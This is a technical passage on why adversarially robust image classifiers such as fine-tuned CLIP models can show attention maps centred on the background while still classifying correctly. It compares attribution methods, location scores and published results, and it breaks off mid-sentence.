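# Why a robust image classifier may attend to the background and still recognise the object

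## What an attention map shows, and when it counts as reversed

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "sheep" or "airplane". To find out which part of the picture led to the answer, researchers draw an attention map, a heat map over the picture that is bright where some quantity inside the classifier is high. In some classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to the picture, the map is brighter over the background than over the object, the opposite of what one would expect, yet the classifier still names the object correctly. "Attention-map reversal" is a descriptive label for this combination, as the field has no standard term.

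CLIP is a widely used model that matches pictures with text. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary CLIP with FARE, a version trained further to resist attacks. In ordinary CLIP, the first layer's attention follows the outlines of objects. In FARE, it gathers on white areas, often blank background. FARE still works as a classifier, with an average accuracy of 56.2% over 16 datasets and 52.8% when an attacker alters the pictures. The same attack reduces ordinary CLIP's accuracy from 69.8% to zero. The maps are examples and the accuracies are averages over whole datasets, so these results don't show how many pictures have both a map focused on the background and a right answer.

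### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, chosen to make a classifier err. A budget, written ε (epsilon), limits its size: in the most common setting the attacker may move every colour value of every pixel by at most ε. A budget of 4/255 means four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. Adversarial training is training on pictures with such changes in them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as two nested problems:

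$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its correct class, θ is the model's parameters, S is the set of perturbations δ within the budget, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum represents an attacker who looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

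Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, adding ε to each pixel value or subtracting it, according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and after each one limits the total change to ε per pixel value. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD attacks, and it reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tested.

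A robust model here is one trained against adversarial attacks. Applying this training to an existing model is called adversarial fine-tuning, and it is the usual method for CLIP because training from scratch against attacks takes too much compute. FARE and the older TeCoA are both adversarial fine-tuning methods. TeCoA uses class labels, while FARE uses no labels and keeps the new model's output close to that of the original CLIP.

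The objective has no term for location. A model can reach a low loss under attack by using the sheep or by using the grass, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. Whether the attention map falls on the object or the background therefore has to be determined by experiment.

### How CLIP and vision transformers classify

CLIP has two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encoder handles pictures, the other text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. To classify, a user writes one short description per class ("a photo of a sheep"), and CLIP compares the picture's embedding $z_v$ with the embedding $z_{t,i}$ of each description:

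$$p(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\tau\cos(z_v,z_{t,i}))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\cos(z_v,z_{t,j}))}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a scaling constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest value. The whole image enters this formula as one vector, without separate entries for sheep and grass. Any map therefore has to come from an earlier stage of the computation, and whoever makes the map has to choose that stage.

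In many CLIP models the picture encoder is a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this design, which cuts a picture into square patches and turns each into a token, one vector in a sequence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, in patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. One more goes in front, the CLS token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final state represents the whole picture. Each layer then does two things to the tokens z:

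$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN only rescales. In the attention step, every token produces a query, a key and a value. Comparing the CLS token's query with the key of patch i gives a weight $a_i$. The weights sum to one, and the CLS token receives the weighted average of the values, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. Several heads do this in parallel with different parameters. The standard Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one image gives 144 sets of CLS attention weights.

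The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, which add a layer's output to what the token already held. An object patch therefore keeps its content even if the CLS token gives it almost no weight in the first layer, and the eleven later layers can still pass that content on. Patches also exchange content, so from the second layer on, the token at a patch of grass may hold information that came from the sheep. Drawing attention as a heat map over the picture assumes that each token still represents the patch at its position.

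### Four maps that share one name

Researchers use the word "attention" for at least four different heat maps.

Raw attention weights are the $a_i$ above, taken from one layer, often averaged over the heads and laid out on the patch grid. Nie and colleagues show this kind of map for the first layer. It shows how much of each patch's value goes into the average but not what that value contains, so a patch with a large weight may add a vector that hardly affects the class score. The map is also the same for every class, and it covers only a small part of the model's computation because it comes from one layer. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives CLIP's image embedding as approximately a sum, with a separate term for each attention layer.

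Grad-CAM produces a heat map for a chosen class from a chosen layer of the network. The layer contains feature maps, called channels, each of which records where some pattern occurs. A channel's weight is the gradient of the class score averaged over all positions in that channel, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the channels. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, the older type of image network that slides small filters over the picture, and it needs an adjustment for CLIP's transformers. Only the CLS token enters CLIP's score, so the patch tokens of the final layer have no gradient, and Zhao and colleagues had to take their features from the layer before.

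An input-gradient map traces the gradient back to the pixels and shows, for each one, how fast the loss or the class score would change if that pixel changed a little. Attackers use the same gradient. To a first approximation, an attack with budget ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the picture. Adversarial training tends to reduce that sum, so we should expect robust and ordinary models to differ in this map more or less by construction. Sensitivity also differs from contribution, because a region can be essential to the answer even though no tiny change within it makes a difference.

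The last kind of map exists only for models such as CLIP that compare pictures with text. It multiplies each patch's final embedding by the embedding of the class description, and patches with a high product appear bright. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a similarity map. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) calls nearly the same thing "text-guided attention", though the formula contains no attention weights. A transformer-based CLIP doesn't use the final patch embeddings to compute its score, so a patch can match the text without contributing to the answer. Li and colleagues also rescale each map so its values run from 0 to 1, which makes a map with tiny differences look as vivid as one with large differences.

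These maps can disagree about the same picture without any of them being wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared nine maps for a single photograph and the sentence "A dog is playing with frisbee", including last-layer attention, Grad-CAM and two similarity maps. They scored each map by deleting and inserting pixels in the order the map ranked them, over 100 steps, and measuring the average effect on how well CLIP matched the image to the sentence. Their own method scored best, as one would expect in the paper that introduces it, but the example is reason enough to ask which map a claim about "attention" is based on.

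The choice of map also matters in practice. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to keep its similarity map steady under attack, and got 41.96% accuracy on attacked pictures, averaged over 16 datasets. They got 29.47% when they used Grad-CAM maps in the same procedure.

### Scoring where a map falls

Measuring how wrong a map looks requires an outline of the object, ideally a box or mask from a human annotator. A location score is any measure of how much the map overlaps that outline, and two such scores are common.

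Intersection over union (IoU) first converts the map into a region M, by keeping every patch above a threshold. It then divides the area that M shares with the object O by the area that the two cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap O|}{|M\cup O|}$$

The foreground share needs no threshold. With $A_i$ for the map's value at patch i, and $G_i$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, it is

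$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_i A_iG_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Li and colleagues average this quantity over pictures and classes to measure how much of CLIP's self-attention lands on objects.

For example, a picture might be divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, of which 4 show a sheep and 12 show grass. Map A has 60% of its mass on the sheep, spread evenly within each region, so each sheep patch holds 15% and each grass patch about 3.3%. Map B has 10% on the sheep, also spread evenly, so each sheep patch holds 2.5% and each grass patch 7.5%. To compute the IoU, we keep every patch above the average value of 1/16, or 6.25%.

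| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mass on the sheep | 60% | 10% |
| That share divided by the sheep's area (25%) | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| IoU with the sheep | 1 | 0 |
| IoU with the grass | 0 | 1 |

The row that takes area into account is the one to use for deciding whether a map is reversed. A flat map would put 25% of its mass on the sheep, because the sheep fills 25% of the picture. A map with 30% on the sheep has most of its mass on grass, but the average sheep patch still gets more than the average grass patch. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of attacks on robot controllers, uses a similar baseline. A region that filled 3.5% of the camera picture received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the robot's instruction, which is below chance. After the attackers put an adversarial sticker there, it received 28 to 33%. Map B's share on the sheep is 0.4 times the chance level, so the map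 counts as reversed if the model also answers "sheep".

IoU is more fragile than the share. If the threshold is lowered to 3%, map A's region becomes the whole picture and the IoU falls to 4/16, or 0.25, although no value in the map has changed. At the old threshold, moving all of the 60% onto two of the four sheep patches lowers the IoU to 0.5 but leaves the share unchanged.

Neither location score depends on the model's answer or shows where the evidence for it came from. Suppose map B consists of attention weights, with 0.10 on the sheep and 0.90 on the grass, and that the value of a sheep patch adds 9 points to the score for "sheep" per unit of weight, while the value of a grass patch adds 0.1. The sheep then supplies 0.10 × 9 = 0.9 points and the grass 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the sheep provides ten times as much evidence even though the grass gets nine tenths of the attention. If the two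 values were swapped, the grass would supply nearly all the evidence, but the map and both its location scores would stay the same.

Telling these cases apart requires a dependence test, which changes part of the picture or the model and measures the effect on the prediction. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) ran a simple one in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. They masked the patches that their map scored highest, which covered more than half of the picture, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

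### Three shifts that look alike

Reports of attention "shifting to the background" cover three separate events, and only some of them are reversals.

An attack can move the map on a single picture. Yu and colleagues attacked ordinary CLIP and compared its similarity maps before and after. The bright area moved to another object or to the background, or disappeared, and the prediction became wrong. This is not a reversal, because the answer is wrong. Some movement is expected anyway, since they computed the map against the description of the true class, and the attack weakens the picture's match with that description. In *Generalist++* (2025), an adversarially trained model labels an airplane as a bird, and its Grad-CAM map lies on blue sky. This is not a reversal either, because the label is wrong. The researchers chose pictures that the older models got wrong, so the examples cannot show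 how often a map on the sky goes with the right answer.

Training can change the attention map on an unaltered picture, as in the comparison of FARE with ordinary CLIP. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in convolutional networks. It compares standard adversarial training with UIAT, a variant that also trains on inverse perturbations, which are small changes that make the model more confident of the correct class. As the inverse perturbation grows, the UIAT model's map gains far more overlap with the background than the standard model's does, and no extra overlap with the object. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, presents the comparison again.

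This comparison is weaker evidence about clean pictures than it looks. The effect grows with a perturbation, so the changes to the picture and to the model both contribute to it. Both models are robust, so the comparison isolates what UIAT adds, not what adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues also define the foreground as the region of high class activation, which means they judge one heat map against another.

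A model's map may also have favoured the background before any robust training. Li and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP's similarity maps score background above objects. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the CLS token falls inside the annotated box around the object. It did so in 42.7% of pictures for an ordinary vision transformer and 68.4% for a convolutional network. If such a model's map favours the background after adversarial training, the training may not have caused it.

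The evidence on ordinary CLIP seems to conflict. Nie and colleagues find its attention on objects, Li and colleagues find it on the background, and Yu and colleagues treat its maps on clean pictures as well placed and use them as a training target. Part of the conflict arises because Nie's map comes from the first layer and Li's from the last. The disagreement between Li and Yu is harder to explain, since both use similarity maps. Li's result probably deserves more weight, because Li and colleagues measured foreground and background scores over several datasets, while Yu and colleagues rely on a handful of pictures. Showing that robust training reversed a map requires comparing the same kind of map, from the same layer and on the same clean pictures, before and after the training.

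If a study meets that standard, and the map still highlights the grass while the model still classifies the image as "sheep", there are five possible explanations. Some of them can be true at the same time, and different models may need different explanations.

- The background map is a failure: a robust model ought to rely on the object, and better training would put the map back there.
- It is a filter: the early layers draw on plain, stable regions where a small perturbation does little, and later layers recognise the object.
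- The background patches hold information about the object, which the attention layers have copied into them.
- The map is misleading, because the prediction rests on the object and the heat map fails to show it.
- The model really does rely on context, so that grass counts as evidence for sheep.

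## The case that robust models should attend to the object

A classifier that recognises sheep by the animal itself still works when the sheep is on a beach, while one that relies on grass fails. Researchers call a model "right for the right reasons" when its accuracy comes from features that define the class rather than accidental patterns in the training pictures. By that standard, a map of the model's attention that favours the background suggests a problem even when the answer is correct.

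Adversarial training gives a further reason to expect attention on the object, because any part of the picture that affects the answer also gives the attacker something to change. With $g_i$ for the loss gradient at pixel value i, the approximate limit on what an attack can add to the loss splits into an object part and a background part:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|=\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{object}}|g_i|+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}}|g_i|\Big)$$

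Suppose the object fills a quarter of the picture and the model is equally sensitive everywhere. Three quarters of what the attacker can gain then comes from the background. If the background holds no information about the class, the model can become insensitive to it without becoming less accurate, and its loss under attack will fall. Adversarial training should therefore push sensitivity towards the object, even though its objective has no term for location.

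Some direct evidence supports the link between small gradients and robustness. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalties. A network with a penalty on its input gradients classified 51% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with between 11% and 36% for networks with a penalty on the weights of a single layer.

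The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the background is uninformative. If most sheep in the training pictures stand on grass, sensitivity to grass helps the model as well as hurts it, so adversarial training may preserve that sensitivity.

### Gradients that look like objects

The idea that robustness improves attention came from input-gradient maps. These maps tend to look like random speckle in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained networks researchers saw recognisable edges and shapes, a property they call perceptually aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), often cited for this observation, concluded that robust and ordinary networks learn fundamentally different features.

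Etmann and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason for a very simple model, which Santos and colleagues restate. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. With x for the picture and z for the weights, the smallest change that flips the answer has size

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta|$$

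where δ is the angle between x and z. The gradient of the total is z itself, so z is also the gradient map. The more closely the map resembles the picture, the larger the change the attacker needs.

However, under the formula, a classifier is more robust when its weights resemble the whole picture, including the background. Take a picture with two pixels, an object pixel of value 1 and a white background pixel of value 3. A classifier that uses only the object pixel tolerates a change of size 1, and one that uses only the background pixel tolerates a change of size 3. The most robust weights for this picture are (1, 3), which tolerate a change of about 3.16 and put three times as much weight on the background as on the object. A real classifier must also get other pictures right, which limits how closely its weights can match this one, and the result depends on coding black as zero. Still,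 the theorem explains why robust gradients look like pictures but gives no reason for them to favour the object.

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) carried out the fullest early study of what the cleaner maps contain, in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, once normally and once on single-step attacks. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 71.5%, but raised the share of attacks it withstood from under 1% to 81%, at the attack strength used in training.

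Plain gradient maps became easier to interpret after adversarial training. The researchers also used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels and gives a sharper map. Both networks' guided maps highlighted the main object, but only the ordinary network responded to fine texture such as a dog's hair. This suggests that adversarial training changed the scale of the features more than their location.

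Tests on altered pictures supported the same conclusion. A median filter removes weak edges and keeps strong ones, and the more often the researchers applied it, the better the robust network did relative to the ordinary one. They also tested both networks on pictures that kept their outlines but had the texture of another image. The robust ResNet-50 got 11.1% right and the ordinary one 6.9%. Both scores are low, but the ordinary network does better on normal photographs, so the robust network seems to depend more on shape. However, backgrounds also contain shapes with strong edges, such as horizons and fences, and a network that relies on large shapes could still use them.

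### Off-manifold robustness

A more general explanation comes from Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. The realistic pictures form a thin surface within the space of all combinations, which researchers call the data manifold. Any small change δ to a picture has a part $\delta_\parallel$ that runs along this surface, such as slightly thicker wool, and a part $\delta_\perp$ that leaves it, such as added speckle. The model's output f then changes by approximately

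$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta_{\parallel}+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta_{\perp}$$

Off-manifold robustness means that the model responds less to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. The gradient of such a model must therefore lie mostly along the surface. This makes it mostly a realistic change to the picture, and a person who looks at it sees wool or a muzzle instead of speckle.

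Srinivas and Bordt show that Bayes optimal classifiers, which output the true probability of each class given the picture, have off-manifold robustness. They also found it in networks trained with PGD attacks, with a penalty on gradients, and with randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the picture. They scored how natural the gradients look by comparing them with those of generative models, which learn what realistic pictures look like. The score rose with off-manifold robustness.

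This removes speckle from the gradient, but replacing one realistic patch of grass with another is also a change along the surface. To get from the manifold to the object, we need to ask when a Bayes optimal classifier ignores the background. Divide the picture into a signal s, the sheep, and a distractor d, the grass. If the grass adds nothing to what the sheep already reveals about the class, then

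$$p(y\mid s,d)=p(y\mid s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial p(y\mid s,d)}{\partial d}=0$$

and the gradient on the grass is zero. This is the best theoretical case for expecting a robust model's map to fall on the object.

The condition often fails in photographs. Suppose a blurred white animal is equally likely to be a sheep or a polar bear, and grass appears in 80% of sheep pictures and 2% of polar bear pictures. Seeing the grass raises the probability of "sheep" from 50% to about 98%, so an ideal classifier should be very sensitive to it. If the animal is sharp enough to make "sheep" 99.99% certain by itself, the grass changes the probability by almost nothing. The theory therefore predicts that the map will highlight the object in clear pictures and show some sensitivity to context in unclear ones.

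More robustness does not always bring a model closer to the ideal. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and in how natural the gradients look. The argument from Bayes optimality may not apply to a model that has lost a lot of clean accuracy through adversarial training.

### Foreground and background in convolutional networks

Clean-looking gradients do not establish how much of the attribution falls on the object, so the next step is to measure it. Santos and colleagues chose 1,200 pictures from STL-10, a dataset of ten classes such as airplane, deer and ship, and outlined the object in each by hand. They compared networks trained with PGD attacks to networks trained normally, using three convolutional designs. For each picture, they divided the average attribution of an object pixel by that of a background pixel, which adjusts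 for the object's area.

The researchers computed the ratio with six attribution methods, and it was higher for the PGD-trained networks with every method except guided backpropagation. They examined four example pictures more closely with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the real one. The main difference was that the PGD-trained networks had lower attribution on the background. We would expect this if adversarial training removes sensitivity where it has no net benefit.

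For three of the methods, including integrated gradients, the ratio also rose with the PGD-trained network's confidence in its answer. The network may be most confident when it relies on the object. Alternatively, a large, sharp object may produce both high confidence and a map concentrated on the object, without one causing the other.

These results are the strongest evidence that robust convolutional networks attend to the object, but they come from a few designs and ten easy classes. They also conflict with a study by Moayeri and colleagues, which reported that adversarial training makes networks relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. Santos and colleagues object that this study gave no uncertainty estimates and seems to have tried fewer training settings. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that the result is wrong. Both findings might also be true, since where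 attribution falls in a picture need not match the effect of changing its foreground or background.

### Gradient maps of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

For CLIP, the most detailed evidence that robust models should attend to the object comes from Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder against adversarial attacks to improve its maps, which also made it more robust.

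Their procedure resembles FARE. For each training picture x, with original CLIP embedding $I_x$, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_\delta\ \tfrac12\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_z[f_\theta(x+z+\delta)]-I_x\big\rVert^2-h(\delta)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for a change δ that moves the new embedding away from the original one, and the trainer adjusts the encoder to bring the new embedding back towards the original. The random noise z smooths the encoder's output. The function h penalises large changes and rules out changing any pixel value by more than ε. Training doesn't require captions or object outlines.

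Gong and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. Their choice of h makes the penalty close to ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This penalty tends to shrink many small gradients almost to zero and leave a few large ones, so the map becomes sparse. The penalty does not depend on where the remaining gradients lie, so they will lie on the object only if the encoder must use the object to keep its embedding close to the original.

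They fine-tuned a vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches for two passes over ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. They scored the maps on 12,419 pictures with human-drawn outlines in 919 classes. The two scores were the foreground share and the pointing game, which is the percentage of pictures in which the brightest point of the map falls on the object. They computed both for the plain input gradient, Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP, always using the name of the correct class.

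| Map | Brightest point on object: before | After | Foreground share: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 25.8% | 71.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% | 74.0% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% | 87.4% | 60.5% | 62.8% |

Every score improved, and the maps became more stable. When the researchers added random noise too faint for a person to see, the Grad-CAM maps of ordinary CLIP changed noticeably, while those of the fine-tuned model stayed almost the same.

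However, the gains differ greatly between the maps. The input gradient's score in the pointing game rose by 45 percentage points, while the score for Grad-ECLIP, which was designed for CLIP, rose by less than one. Grad-ECLIP's maps already placed most of ordinary CLIP's evidence on the object. If those maps are accurate, fine-tuning mainly removed noise from the gradients and barely changed which part of the picture the model used. When the researchers trained a new classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings, the Grad-CAM score also rose only slightly, from 33.3% to 33.6%.

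To check that the bright pixels in the maps matter, Gong and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from every picture, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when they used the fine-tuned model's maps to choose which pixels to delete. This suggests that a new network can learn more about the class from those pixels, but it is indirect evidence about what the fine-tuned CLIP itself used.

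A small user study in the same paper gives a reason not to infer too much from a well-placed map, since a map can fall on the object even when the object didn't determine the model's answer. Twenty people saw a photograph and four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different unnamed class, and picked the map they thought belonged to the correct class. For pictures the model had classified correctly, they chose the right map 73% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 74% with the fine-tuned version. For pictures it had got wrong, they chose the right map 40% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 65% with the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model produced a convincing map of the object when given the correct class name, even though it had chosen a different class itself.

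### Why the maps of robust CLIP disagree

These results seem to contradict Nie and colleagues' finding that FARE's attention gathers on blank background. Gong and colleagues also tested FARE, and the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on the object in 70.1% of pictures, close to the 74.3% for their own method in the same comparison. A difference between the two training methods therefore cannot explain much of the conflict.

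The background finding and the scores above probably differ mostly because the first concerns attention weights and the second concern gradients. Nie and colleagues also report that FARE's first attention block gives almost the same output for a plain white picture as for ordinary photographs. A term that is the same for every picture has a derivative of zero. The first block could therefore draw heavily on the background in a way that shows up in a map of attention weights but not in a gradient map.

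A further result from Gong and colleagues supports this explanation. They put their fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, and asked it to name the object in each of 144 pictures. They then combined the attention weights of the language model and the picture encoder into one map. Even when they took the best score among the words of each answer, the brightest point fell on the object in only 11 pictures (7.6%), compared with 8 (5.6%) each for ordinary CLIP and FARE. The same kind of fine-tuning that produced well-placed gradient maps left the attention weights mostly off the object.

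The foreground share of these combined maps was 21.8%. The paper does not report the average object size for this set, but ordinary CLIP's speckled gradient map, which should be nearly uniform, had a share of 31% on the larger set. If the objects were of similar size, the combined maps scored below chance. Gong and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to patches of uninformative background with unusually large internal values, a known problem in vision transformers that their training does not fully remove. The language model's attention also contributes to the map, so the encoder may not be the only cause of the poor scores.

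The layer may matter as well. Gong and colleagues display the CLS token's attention in the last layer, where the fine-tuned model shows finer detail, but they do not score it. The background finding comes from the first layer. Even first layers may not be directly comparable, because the same layer number can refer to different stages of processing in different models. Nie and colleagues found that the early blocks of ordinary CLIP most resemble the third to sixth blocks of its robust versions. Separating the effect of the layer from that of the type of map would require scoring attention weights from both layers, and gradients, for one robust CLIP on the same annotated pictures.

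### Training on text-guided attention

If attention should follow the object, a trainer can try to direct it there. In *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) describe two methods for CLIP. They first published TGA-ZSR, the text-guided method, in 2024, and Comp-TGA extends it.

Both start from the similarity map, which they compute as

$$A(x)=f_g(x)\,g(t)^\top$$

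Here $f_g(x)$ holds the patch embeddings, and $g(t)$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "This is a photo of a bear". Yu and colleagues enlarge the result to the size of the picture and normalise it to get a map. They took the map's shift under attack as a clue to why attacks succeed, and trained the model to prevent that shift.

They keep a frozen copy of the original CLIP and fine-tune a second copy, the target model, on attacked pictures $x^a$. The loss is

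$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\lVert A(x_i^a)_{\text{tar}}-A(x_i)_{\text{ori}}\rVert_2+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i\lVert A(x_i)_{\text{tar}}-A(x_i)_{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The term with α pulls the target model's map of the attacked picture towards the original model's map of the clean picture, to undo the shift. The term with β compares the two models on the clean picture, to keep the target model close to what CLIP had already learned.

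Neither term refers to the true position of the object. If the original map falls on the background, both terms reward the target model for keeping it there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the original map sometimes covers irrelevant regions, and Comp-TGA is their remedy. It computes another map, $A_{\text{non}}$, from the sentence "This is not a photo of a bear", which in their examples lights up the background. They subtract this map from 1, so that bright regions become dark and dark regions bright, and multiply the result by the ordinary map:

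$$A_{\text{comp}}(x)=A(x)\odot\big(1-A_{\text{non}}(x)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication patch by patch. Suppose a patch on the bear scores 0.9 in the ordinary map and 0.2 in the "not" map. Its combined value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If a patch of river scores 0.8 in the ordinary map by mistake and 0.9 in the "not" map, its combined value is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08.

Yu and colleagues call the subtracted map "reversed attention", but it is unrelated to attention-map reversal. They invert a background map on purpose to get a better map of the object, whereas attention-map reversal happens in a trained model without anyone intending it.

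They fine-tuned both methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with attacks of budget 1/255, and tested them on 16 datasets. The comparison that gives the headline gains is with PMG-AFT, an earlier method that keeps the fine-tuned model's features close to those of the original. Under PGD attacks TGA-ZSR was 9.58 percentage points more accurate than PMG-AFT, and Comp-TGA 11.95 points. Other attacks gave different results:

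| Attack and budget | PMG-AFT | TGA-ZSR | Comp-TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 32.5% | 42.1% | 44.5% |
| Attack adapted to each method, 1/255 | 29.8% | 39.6% | 42.4% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 19.6% | 11.5% | 15.2% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, almost eliminated the advantage at the same budget, so PGD had probably missed many harmful changes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement against AutoAttack is limited. They used different loss weights for the AutoAttack experiments, so the results in the rows do not all come from the same trained models. When the PGD budget doubled, both methods did worse than PMG-AFT.

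Their breakdown of Comp-TGA also gives reason to doubt that the gain comes from correcting the map under attack. With the classification loss alone, accuracy under PGD attack was 29.5%. Adding the α term, which returns the attacked picture's map to its original place, raised it to 30.7%. Adding the β term, which keeps the model close to the original CLIP on clean pictures, raised it to 44.5%. They did not test the β term without the α term, so the two may work better together than apart. But most of the gain came with the β term, and a constraint of that kind could help wherever the original map fell.

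A trainer who wants attention on the object itself needs outlines of the objects. With the foreground share from the worked example of the sheep, one could add the penalty

$$\lambda\,(1-\text{share})=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i A_i(1-G_i)}{\sum_i A_i}$$

which grows with the portion of the map that falls outside the outline, with λ setting its strength. Foreground-mask training of this kind would reward the right location directly, and ordinary CLIP's mistakes would no longer set the target. The penalty would still act only on the map, so a model could satisfy it while the grass went on supplying the evidence.

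## The case that background attention filters out perturbations

A penalty that moves the attention map back to the object makes sense only if attention on the background does some harm. Nie and colleagues argue that in robust CLIP this attention helps to filter out perturbations before the later layers recognise the object. Their study is also the most direct observation of attention moving to the background, because it compares the same kind of map, from the same layer and on the same clean pictures, before and after adversarial fine-tuning.

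### FARE and TeCoA

The evidence comes mainly from two fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE as an alternative to TeCoA. Both methods leave CLIP's text encoder alone and retrain the image encoder φ on attacked pictures, but they use different losses:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[-\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}\Big],\qquad L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

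Here x is the clean picture, z the attacked one and y the correct class. The score $f_k(z)$ is the cosine between the embedding of z and the description of class k, and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder. TeCoA penalises a poor match with the description of the correct class, and FARE penalises a shift in the embedding.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the embedding can only cause a small change in the class scores. For any description t with text embedding ψ(t),

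$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2}$$

This helps explain how FARE can still recognise the object after its attention has moved. The bound involves only the final embedding, so training can change the inner layers in any way that keeps the embedding close to the original.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for only two passes over ImageNet with ten-step PGD attacks, which took about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP. "TeCoA" can refer to different training recipes. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used two-step attacks with a budget of 1/255, and later researchers switched to ten-step attacks because they gave better results. Nie and colleagues trained their versions of both models on ImageNet for two passes with a budget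 of 4/255.

### Where the robustness comes from

To find out which layers had changed, Nie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of pictures. The outputs of each layer go into a matrix with one row per picture, X for one layer and Y for the other. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, the simplest version of the score is

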